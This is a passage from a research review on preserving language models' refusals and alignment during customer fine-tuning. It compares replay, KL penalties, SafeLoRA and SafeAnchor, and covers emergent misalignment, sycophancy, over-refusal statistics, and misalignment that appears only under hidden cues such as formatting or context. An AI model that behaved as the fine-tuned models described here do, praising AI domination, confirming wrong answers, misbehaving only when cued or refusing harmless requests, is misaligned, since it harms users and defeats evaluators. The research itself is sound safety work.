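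A-GEM lost much of its advantage once the data included harmful examples. With 10% harmful examples, its attack success rate was 16.6% on mathematics, 15.0% on sentiment and 6.8% on programming. A compliant answer to a harmful request produces a gradient that directly opposes the gradient from the stored refusals. A-GEM removes only the part that points against the average gradient of one batch of stored refusals, so the rest can still teach the model to comply.

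DER's protection came with more over-refusal. It refused 14.4% of the harmless requests after training on mathematics, 8.9% after sentiment and 16.1% after programming, compared with about 1% for plain fine-tuning. Lisa's rates were similar for sentiment and higher for the other two. Plain fine-tuning is a poor standard, because a model that answers nearly every harmful request will rarely refuse a harmless one. The comparison also leaves out the model before customisation, so we can't tell how much of DER's over-refusal is new.

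DER needed few stored examples. Cutting them from 250 to 50 raised its attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5% after training on mathematics with 10% harmful data. DER also worked on other models that the team had aligned in the same way. After mathematics training, it lowered the rate from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral 7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma 2B. Task scores were within about 2 points of plain fine-tuning.

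### Supplied answers and old logits tested separately

DER++ trains on stored answers and matches old logits at the same time, so testing only the full method can't separate the effects of the two parts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested each part alone, both together and neither. They trained the released chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in turn: completing Python code, summarising German news articles and answering science questions.

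Their store held 500 WildJailbreak examples, 350 of them harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. They kept only harmful requests that the original model refused and lookalikes that it answered. The stored answers came from the dataset, and the stored logits came from running the original model on those answers. The two kinds of training therefore used the same text and differed only in their target.

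The table shows averages over three task orders. Attack success is measured on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. "Easier" over-refusal is measured on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, and "hard" over-refusal on 500 more difficult ones from OR-Bench.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, easier | Over-refusal, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
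| | Plain | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| | Supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| | Old logits (DER) | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| | Both (DER++) | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| | Plain | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| | Supplied answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| | Old logits (DER) | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| | Both (DER++) | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Matching the old logits kept both models close to their original behaviour, including their faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the hard harmless ones. After training on supplied answers, both models refused almost every harmful request, but they also refused about a quarter of the easier harmless prompts, which the original models had almost always answered.

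The two loss terms explain the difference. Suppose the original model gives a stored refusal a probability of 0.6. The logit penalty starts at zero and opposes any change in either direction, so it preserves the prior. The ordinary loss on that refusal starts at $-\ln 0.6=0.51$ and keeps falling as the probability rises towards 1, so it pushes the probability above its original value, even when the aim is to prevent forgetting.

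DER can preserve a fault even if no stored example displays it. Before customisation, Mistral refused every harmful request in the store, so the stored logits recorded refusals. Matching them kept the model's behaviour on those requests the same, and its behaviour apparently also changed little on other requests, including some harmful ones it had always answered.

On Mistral, adding logit matching to supplied answers reduced over-refusal on the easier prompts from 28.0% to 17.3%, but raised attack success from 1.0% to 7.1%. On Llama, it reduced over-refusal on those prompts from 24.9% to 10.5% and barely affected attack success. Whether a developer should prefer the combination depends on the starting model and on which error does more harm.

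Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe the two parts as non-additive, but for Mistral that was almost inevitable because the attack success rate can't fall below zero. Compared with plain training, supplied answers lowered the rate by 68.6 points and logit matching lowered it by 22.9. Adding those reductions would take the rate from 69.6% to below −20%. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the two parts interact inside the model.

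These differences would not have shown up in the task scores. Mistral's average code completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, and its science and summary scores also stayed well above the original model's or close to those from plain training. A customer who tested only the new tasks would not notice that the model had started refusing two-thirds of the hard harmless prompts.

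Several checks supported the findings. Replay changes the number of training steps and the mix of examples in each batch, so the team repeated plain training with the same batches but the replay losses switched off. Average error rates changed by at most 3.3 points. Three runs with different random seeds showed the same pattern. On Gemma 2 9B, tested in one task order, attack success was 2.1% before customisation, 15.4% after plain training, 1.2% with supplied answers and 2.1% with old logits.

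### Changing the mix of stored examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested whether putting more harmless lookalikes in the store reduces over-refusal. They used DER++ on Mistral in two task orders, changing the split between harmful and harmless examples from 70:30 to 50:50 while keeping the total at 500.

| Task order | Split | Attack success | Over-refusal, easier | Over-refusal, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
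| Science, summaries, code | 70:30 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
| | 50:50 | 13.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
| Summaries, code, science | 70:30 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 64.6% |
| | 50:50 | 7.9% | 16.8% | 50.0% |

The change helped by 11 to 15 points on the hard prompts and made little difference on the easier ones. With an even split, Mistral still refused almost four times as many hard harmless prompts as it had before customisation. A better balance in the store can reduce the side effect of supplied refusals, but nothing in this test suggests that it can eliminate that effect.

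### Why the two verdicts on DER differ

Alssum and colleagues found that DER nearly eliminated harmful answers, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that it left Mistral answering 46.7% of harmful requests. The most likely reason for the difference is the starting model. Alssum and colleagues had just trained their models to refuse, using WildJailbreak, and then filled the store from the same data, so the stored logits came from a model that had already learned those refusals. When the reference model already gives a stored refusal a probability close to 1, matching its logits is nearly the same as training on the refusal itself.

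Mistral provides the clearest comparison. When Alssum and colleagues aligned a pretrained Mistral 7B themselves, DER held attack success to 7.1%. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado started from Mistral's own chat version, which answered 52.1% of harmful requests, DER ended close to that figure. The test requests and judges differ, but that probably doesn't explain a 40-point gap. Llama 3 started at 5.8% and finished at 4.9% with DER, which also suggests that the result depends on the starting model.

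The ranking of the two kinds of replay also reverses between the two studies. Alssum and colleagues trained on data with 10% harmful examples and tested ordinary mixing of safety examples with supplied answers, as Bianchi and colleagues had proposed. On mathematics, this left attack success at 5.8%, compared with 2.3% for DER. In the later study, by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, supplied answers were far safer than DER on Mistral. The studies differed in their starting models, the weight given to replay and the presence of harmful data. In the first, stored safety examples made up about 5% of the mix, half the share of harmful examples. In the second, replay had the same weight as the task, and all the task data were harmless.

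A developer should therefore measure the starting model's attack success and over-refusal before choosing a method. DER suits a model that is already acceptable on both measures. If the model answers too many harmful requests, training it on supplied refusals can correct this, but that is further safety training and needs its own check for over-refusal.

### SafeLoRA in the same tests

SafeLoRA, which projects LoRA updates after training, did worse than replay in both studies. With 10% harmful data, Alssum and colleagues measured attack success rates for SafeLoRA of 24.4% on mathematics, 72.4% on sentiment and 35.5% on programming. However, it had the highest mathematics score of the protected models, at 23.0%.

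In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests, DER brought Llama's attack success and over-refusal rates to within 3 percentage points of their original values, while SafeLoRA brought them roughly halfway back. On Mistral, raising SafeLoRA's similarity threshold did not consistently lower attack success. In one task order, attack success was 77.5% at a threshold of 0.1, 72.9% at 0.3 and 77.5% at 0.5. It came close to the original rate only at 1.0, where the method projects every layer.

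The comparison is somewhat unfair to SafeLoRA. The team did not tune the threshold for each model, and they applied the projection only after all three tasks, so each later update was trained on top of an unprojected one. SafeLoRA can also repair a finished model without safety examples, which replay cannot do.

### Repeated customisation

Companies often customise a model more than once, and the damage can build up. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran plain training in all six possible orders of their three tasks. Attack success always ended above the original model's rate, but it ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% on Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% on Llama. Much of this variation is still visible after averaging each pair of orders that end with the same task.

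| Last task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 62.5% | 22.1% |
| German summaries | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |

Training a fresh Llama model on science questions raised attack success only from 5.8% to 10.4%. Training on the same data did much more harm when it came after the other two tasks. A safety test on a single customisation can therefore badly underestimate the harm the same data will do to an already customised model. Later training can also reverse some of the damage. In one sequence, training on code last lowered Mistral's attack success rate from 72.9% to 57.9%.

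Even three rounds of training on Python code alone, with a third as much data in total, raised attack success by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. With DER++, both models finished below their original HarmBench rates in all six orders, with averages of 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama. On another set of harmful requests, however, Llama answered 4.7% with DER++, compared with 4.1% before customisation.

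Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, designed a method specifically for such sequences. It combines several of the techniques described so far:

1. Run the model on 500 safety examples and compute the Fisher information for each LoRA layer. Unlike EWC, keep track of how weights act together, and find the combinations that matter most to the model's safe answers. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the total.
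2. While training on the new field, remove the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. Relax this in layers that matter less for safety.
3. Add a KL penalty on the safety examples.
4. After each field, send the model 200 harmful requests. If refusals have dropped by more than 5%, train on a mixture of safety and task examples for 200 steps.
5. Recompute the important directions and merge them with the old ones before the next field.

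The second step resembles A-GEM, but it blocks several directions instead of one, and blocks movement both ways along them.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, law and programming in turn. Their safety score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. With plain LoRA training, the score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6. With SafeAnchor, it fell to 89.8, then 87.1, then 85.2. The average task score was 61.4 with SafeAnchor and 62.7 with plain training. The safety score was 64.8 with 10% safety data from BeaverTails mixed in, 61.3 with SafeLoRA and 52.1 with EWC.

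Most of the benefit came from the gradient projection. A strict version raised the safety score from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered task performance by 4.4 points. Relaxing it in less important layers raised the safety score to 82.4 and recovered more than half of the lost task performance. The KL penalty then added 1.3 points, and the triggered replay added 1.5.

SafeAnchor slows the loss but doesn't stop it. When the team added finance and general science, the score kept falling by about 2 points per field and ended at 81.6, compared with 24.9 for plain training. One possible cause is that the KL penalty compares the model with its state before training on the current field, not with the original model, so it also preserves earlier damage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado avoided this by storing the original model's logits once and reusing them throughout.

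Task order made little difference in these experiments. Across the six orders, final scores ranged from 40.5 to 44.9 with plain training and from 83.9 to 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results varied far more, but they used different tasks and a different measure, so neither study shows how much order matters in general.

SafeAnchor's scores also warrant caution. Mistral 7B Instruct started at 88.7. Even with perfect truthfulness and no bias, the model would have had to refuse at least 66% of the harmful requests to reach that score. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that their version answered 52.1% of requests from the same test set. A different model version or judge might explain the gap, but it is large. Guo and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal, so part of the improvement could come from the model refusing too much.

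Bach and colleagues instead leave out the training examples most likely to do damage, which requires no safety data. They tested this on four tasks in sequence. In each batch, they discard examples with unusually high or low losses, measure the gradient each remaining example produces, and train on the 20% of the batch closest to the median. The table gives average attack success rates over the four stages.

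| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Fifth nearest the median gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The KL penalty hardly helped, and EWC helped substantially on only one model. Choosing examples by gradient worked better on all three models. As the random selection shows, some of that gain came from training on less data, but most of it did not. Task performance matched or exceeded that of plain training, and the selection added 51% to the computation. On HarmBench, the rate for Llama was 5.0% with selection, 27.8% with plain training and 31.0% with EWC.

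The weak result for the KL penalty is consistent with the good results for DER. DER compares the models on stored refusals, and how strong a penalty is and where it is applied can matter as much as its type.

### Why a stable refusal direction did not mean safety

Checking thousands of answers after every customisation is slow, so researchers have looked for something inside the model that they could monitor or hold fixed instead. The leading candidate is the refusal direction. To find it, they record a layer's activations, the numbers it computes for a given prompt, and average them separately over harmful and harmless requests:

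$$r=\text{mean activation}_{\text{harmful}}-\text{mean activation}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding this direction to a model's activations can make it refuse, and removing it can make it comply.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the refusal direction drifts during fine-tuning in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, most sharply at the start. They proposed that this drift is a main cause of lost refusals. Their method, ProCon, penalises changes in how far each training token's activation extends along the original direction. A moderate penalty reduced the drift and the harmful answers, but a strong one also hurt performance on the new task. They got better results with a strong penalty early in training and 1,000 added safety examples.

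Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then tested whether the amount of drift predicts safety. They extracted a new direction from each customised model and computed its cosine similarity to the original. They also removed each model's own direction and counted how many of its refusals disappeared.

| Model | Training | Similarity to original direction | Attack success | Refusals removed with the direction |
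|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% |
| | Plain | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% |
| | Supplied answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| | Old logits | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
| | Plain | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| | Supplied answers | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| | Old logits | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |

(The negative figure means that refusals increased, but the plainly trained Mistral refused only 15% of 60 test requests, so a few answers make a large percentage.)

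On Mistral, plain training rotated the direction by about 43 degrees and made the model more dangerous, while supplied answers rotated it by about 44 degrees and made the model refuse almost all harmful requests. The angle therefore measures how much the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests has changed, but not whether the change was an improvement. A model can also keep the direction but act on it too rarely, as the original Mistral did.

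The last column suggests a second reason. Removing the direction eliminated 69% of the original Llama's refusals, but only 6% after the model was trained on supplied answers. The retrained model refused just as firmly, but through some other mechanism. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that they examined only one layer in each model, and that a different layer or direction might account for the remaining refusals.

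Other work also suggests that one direction is too few. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), removing a safety-based direction from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models almost eliminated refusals on two sets of harmful requests. But the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories that call for refusal for reasons other than safety. *RefusalGuard* replaces the single direction with a cone spanned by several directions. It also measures separately how activations move relative to the original cone and how a newly estimated cone differs from the original.

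These results limit ProCon's explanation but don't refute it. When a well-aligned model trains only on a customer's data, drift in the refusal direction and lost refusals can occur together, and holding the direction steady may help preserve refusals. On Llama, the version that kept the direction steadiest was nearly as safe as the safest one.

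## When the customisation data teach bad behaviour

A customer's data can look ordinary and still be bad throughout, like a set of medical answers that are subtly wrong. Training on such data can cause emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads beyond the subject of the data. This is harder for prior preservation to prevent than accidental loss, because the data push the model towards the unwanted change.

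### The insecure-code experiment

Researchers first reported the effect in February 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, reports that the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected. But when users asked it unrelated, harmless questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, did so about 50% of the time.

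The bad behaviour is less common than the answers to the eight questions suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers who discovered it chose those questions because they drew interesting answers, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. If forgetting were the only cause, any coding data that left out good behaviour should have done similar damage. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the answers imply.

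This broad misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so a test of refusals alone could miss the problem.

The base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B became misaligned after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. This is the strongest evidence against forgetting as the cause, because a base model has had no alignment training and so has little alignment to forget. The measurement is rough, however. The model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a small web application, where insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart.

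Forgetting may still contribute. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it (a correlation of −0.60), though they caution that the correlation could reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. They also found misalignment less often than earlier work implied. Of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights.

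In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the misalignment appeared late, after the model had mostly learned the task. Stopping early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would work, based on their own training curves. A company would also find it hard to apply, because Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe stopping point by comparing each model with a matching model trained on secure code. A company that doesn't know its customer's data are bad has no such model to compare with.

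### Why a general change is easier to learn

Why doesn't the model just learn to write insecure code? A toy model suggests a reason. Suppose a number measures how bad the model's advice is, with 0 for good advice and 1 for the bad advice in the data. On medical questions the number is $n+ag$, where $n$ stands for weights that matter only for medicine and $g$ for weights that affect advice on everything. On all other questions it is $ag$. Both weights start at 0, and the customer's data are all medical, so the loss is

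$$(n+ag-1)^2$$

If $a=3$, a small change to $g$ has three times the effect of the same change to $n$. Gradient descent therefore moves $g$ three times as fast, and training ends at $n=0.1$ and $g=0.3$. The model gives the bad medical advice it was shown, but its advice on everything else has also moved to 0.9. The narrow solution, $n=1$ and $g=0$, fits the data equally well but requires ten times the squared movement in the weights. Penalising that movement, as weight anchoring does, would not favour the narrow solution, but penalising changed answers to other questions would, because that penalty is zero only when $g=0$.

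In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, researchers trained models to give bad medical advice while using a KL penalty to preserve their behaviour in other domains. The trained models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

Ordinary training nevertheless favoured the general solution, which had a lower loss on the training data, even after allowing for the size of the weight change, and was harmed less by random disturbances. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned. This would not happen in the toy model, where the narrow solution already has zero loss, but gradient descent could still reduce the real models' loss by moving them towards the general solution. A developer who relies on a KL penalty would therefore have to keep it on for as long as the model trains on such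 data, including in any later round of customisation.

### Defences compared on four harmful datasets

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen 2.5 on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They asked the trained models the original eight general questions, each in three formats, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

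A good defence in this study also lets the model learn the customer's task, even though the task is to give bad advice. A company usually can't tell which datasets are harmful, so it needs a defence that doesn't obstruct learning in general.

Several of the defences are forms of prior preservation. The KL penalty limits how far the model's outputs move from the original's on the customer's own data. Interleaving is a form of replay that mixes ordinary requests and helpful answers from a public dataset, WildGuardMix, into the customer's examples. Another version replaces the public answers with the original model's own. The team also tested a penalty on changes in the hidden layers and two methods that make the model "evil" during training, through its activations or its system prompt, so that training needs to change its weights less. Both methods remove this influence after training.

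The table gives results for the 7-billion-weight model on legal data, in per cent.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Incoherent general answers | Bad legal advice learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| KL penalty | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| Random interleaving (5%) | 2.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| Selected interleaving (5%) | 0.8 | 15.0 | 21.7 |
| Self-generated answers (5%) | 2.5 | 14.5 | 23.4 |
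| Self-generated answers (20%) | 1.3 | 16.1 | 22.5 |
| Hidden-layer penalty | 26.8 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| "Evil" activations | 1.0 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| "Evil" system prompt | 16.5 | 13.6 | 18.1 |

The KL penalty and interleaving removed about nine-tenths of the broad misalignment, but the KL penalty also prevented most of the intended learning. Interleaving did not, though many of the model's answers remained incoherent. The hidden-layer penalty had almost no effect at any of the five strengths the team tried, so it was probably too weak to test the idea fairly.

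Kaczér and colleagues' main comparison lists the 1.3% for self-generated answers beside methods that added 5% of data, but that figure matches the result for 20% in their detailed tables. At 5%, self-generated answers did no better than random public ones on this dataset.

Most scores come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little. Repeating the KL-penalty run on the same legal data gave 3.0% instead of 2.2%.

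### Choosing the safety examples

The selected interleaving uses a rule that looks for examples on which aligned and misaligned models differ most. For each candidate example $d$, a request with an answer, the team measured the average loss per answer token under the aligned model, $L_{\text{aligned}}$, and under several deliberately misaligned models, averaged as $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$. They ranked the examples by

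$$s(d)=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

If the aligned model's loss is 0.5 and the misaligned models' is 0.8, the score is 0.6, ignoring $\varepsilon$. Losses of 2.0 and 2.3 differ by the same amount but score only 0.15. The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps short answers that the aligned model predicts almost perfectly from scoring too high. Losses of 0.01 and 0.04 would score 3 without it, but only 0.27 with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

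An example does little to prevent misalignment if aligned and misaligned models predict it equally well. On a high-scoring example, the loss rises as a model starts to become misaligned, so training on the example counteracts the change. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the customer's dataset, so examples can be chosen without knowing what the customer will send. Examples chosen using models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice also protected the model when it was trained on insecure code. Scoring 10,000 candidates takes less than one GPU-hour, and the scores can be reused for many customers.

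Choosing examples by score alone isn't enough, because many of the top ones are refusals, which misaligned models often fail to produce. Training on these refusals made answers to general questions less coherent, so the team dropped any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" among its first ten words. On the smaller model's legal data, this filter reduced broad misalignment from 2.4%, no better than with randomly chosen examples, to 0.8%. Stored refusals therefore seem to be a poor choice here, even though they work well for preserving a model's refusals.

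On the larger model, the advantage of selection was less consistent. The table shows broad misalignment in per cent, with all interleaving at 5%.

| Qwen 2.5 32B | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.2 | 40.8 | 35.4 | 40.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.0 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Random interleaving | 0.8 | 3.2 | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| Selected interleaving | 0.3 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
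| Self-generated answers | 0.0 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 5.3 |

Selecting the added data worked better than choosing it at random on code and medicine, but not on law or security. With 20% added data, selection did better on all four. Self-generated answers protected the model about as well as random public ones and kept it more coherent. On legal data, 1.7% of the model's general answers were incoherent with self-generated data, compared with 7.6% with random public data.

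### What a KL penalty stops a model learning

Kaczér and colleagues also trained the smaller model on harmless tasks that require it to change a lot. In one, they redefined the arithmetic operators. With + and × swapped, for example, "4 + 2" equals 8. In another, the model answered questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

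| Task | Before | Ordinary training | KL penalty | Selected interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal arithmetic | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 | 37.1 |
| + and × swapped | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 36.1 |
| All four operators redefined | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Faroese questions | 0.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty completely prevented the model from learning the redefined operators but did not hurt its Faroese. This is likely because the original model gives a very high probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so every correct answer under the new rules conflicts with its predictions. It gives no such high probability to any one answer for most Faroese questions, so the penalty has little effect there.

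It is still surprising that the model learned nothing, because the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.1. If the training loss and the penalty were averaged over the same tokens, and the divergence was measured from the old model to the new one, the combined loss would be lowest when the new model gave a probability of $1/1.1$, or about 91%, to a training token that the old model gave zero probability. Either the penalty was stronger in practice than its weight suggests, or the model needed more training to overcome it.

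The effect was milder in reinforcement learning. Training on school mathematics raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the final accuracy was still 87.7%, but with a weight of 1 it was 61.3%, lower than before training. These are averages over three runs. Redefined arithmetic is an extreme test, and few customers will need a model to contradict itself so thoroughly, but a company that used the same KL strength for every customer would disappoint some of them.

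### When 300 aligned examples were not enough

In *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, mixing in safe data failed and even made general alignment slightly worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers to try to protect its alignment. Giving these examples more weight in the mix helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty computed on the same examples gave a better trade-off between alignment and task learning, as did a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers. Both beat more elaborate techniques, including SafeLoRA.

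The disagreement may come from the variety of safety examples. Their number doesn't explain it, since Kaczér and colleagues' 5% comes to 270 examples, slightly fewer than Azarbal and colleagues had. WildGuardMix covers many kinds of request, while Azarbal and colleagues' set had only 221 distinct examples. When they switched to a more diverse safety dataset, mixing worked better.

The two KL penalties also use different data. Kaczér and colleagues computed theirs on the harmful data, and Azarbal and colleagues computed theirs on the aligned examples. The second kind leaves the model free to change its answers to the customer's prompts, so it should interfere less with learning. Its clear advantage over ordinary mixing is surprising, as one reader commented under the post. If the original model had written the aligned answers, training on them would have the same gradient on average as the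 KL penalty. The results could still differ because the answers came from another writer, because of the weight given to them, or because a full set of probabilities contains more information.

The tests also used different thresholds for misalignment. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer that scored below 80 for alignment as misaligned, because the original model never scored lower, while Kaczér and colleagues used a threshold of 30. A defence that raised an answer's score from 20 to 50 would therefore succeed on the second test but fail on the first.

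*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examined this kind of disagreement, again with Qwen 2.5 at both sizes. No single property of the interleaved data explained why some studies found that interleaving worked and others didn't. Much of the gap came from the evaluation, because the standard questions are very short and longer ones gave substantially different measurements of misalignment. This probably explains only part of the difference between these two teams, since both took their general questions from the standard set. Neither team's figures can therefore show how a model behaves with longer prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) similarly argues that measured misalignment may partly reflect dataset artefacts, response length and the choice of evaluation.

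### Sycophancy from correct answers

Azarbal and colleagues' second experiment shows that data can teach a bad habit without containing any bad answers. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the model's replies were always both correct and agreeable.

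Training improved the model's mathematics but also made it more likely to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected. This sycophancy was strongest in mathematics but spread to questions about capital cities and medicine. To prevent it, the team used examples in which the assistant corrects a user who is wrong about a capital city. A KL penalty on these examples looked promising, as did keeping the model's internal representations of them steady. The best trade-off came from removing the part of each task gradient that lay along the gradient of these examples. The results varied widely across six runs, so the ranking is tentative.

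SafeLoRA did poorly here, which fits the objection that the difference between a chat model and its base model may contain sycophancy. The team also suspect this is the cause but didn't isolate it.

### How closely safety examples must match

Only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic; the corrections about capital cities did not. The team found that safety examples generally helped most on subjects close to the ones they covered.

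They studied this in a simpler setting, where Gemma learned to name a colour given a point on a plane and a trigger word. The trigger words came from categories such as foods, animals, positive emotions and random strings. After the model had learned the rule perfectly, the team reversed the colours for positive emotions only, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

Adding examples with one trigger word from another category mostly taught the model that one word. With five words from a category, the model recovered more of that category and some of the others. Random strings recovered quickly, often from a single word. Negative emotions, the category closest to the one that had changed, were the hardest to restore and helped other categories least. This suggests that prompts similar to the bad data need the most safety examples.

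Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found the same pattern in full-sized experiments. They used the original model's internal activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average of the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and how bad the answer was averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Some of this may reflect the type of question, because open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data for three of the four datasets.

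### Misalignment hidden behind a cue

If prompts similar to the bad data are the hardest to protect, a general test may miss the misalignment that remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%. With the same system prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mix was insecure code. Training on insecure code first and then on as many as 10,000 helpful conversations also left misalignment that a coding cue could bring back.

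The subject of a question can act as a cue too. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

This weakens the case for interleaving, and Mai and Kaczér, two of the researchers who had recommended it, soon confirmed the problem in *ContextLift* (2026). They used the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model and the same harmful advice, this time with 20% ordinary safe data. General questions drew misaligned answers only 1.9% to 5.6% of the time. When they put one sentence about the user's situation before each question, the rate rose to between 18.9% and 58.2%. A legal cue, for example, might say that the user is in a dispute with a landlord, without asking for advice about it.

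They explain this as a shortcut the model has learned. In the training mix, legal situations appear only with bad answers and never in the ordinary safe examples, so the model can fit all the data by treating a legal situation as the signal to misbehave.

To break that link, ContextLift takes opening sentences from random customer prompts and attaches them to copies of the safe examples, leaving the good answers unchanged. These copies replace half the safety data, so training takes no extra compute. The method needs no labels and no knowledge of what is wrong with the customer's data. The table shows the percentage of answers to cued questions that were misaligned, averaged over three runs.

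| Safety data added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Ordinary safe examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half replaced by plain copies | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Copies with everyday situations | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Copies with the customer's situations | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Everyday situations provided most of the benefit, even though they were unrelated to the customer's subject. So the safety examples mainly need to look like real prompts, with some background before the request, though matching the subject helps further. The model still gave the bad advice when users asked for it directly. ContextLift did not measurably reduce performance on four harmless tasks.

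Mai and Kaczér tested one model with one judge. Their cues came from the same fields as the attached sentences, and this overlap favours the method. The method can't protect against cues that never appear in the customer's prompts, such as a particular output format. They also didn't test KL penalties with cues, so it is unknown whether the penalties remove misalignment or hide it in the same way.

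The change of judge had a large effect. Mai and Kaczér classed 94.1% of the undefended model's legal advice as misaligned, compared with 22.7% in the earlier study, which used the same training data. They used a newer judging model and counted only coherent answers, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

### Blocking selected internal features

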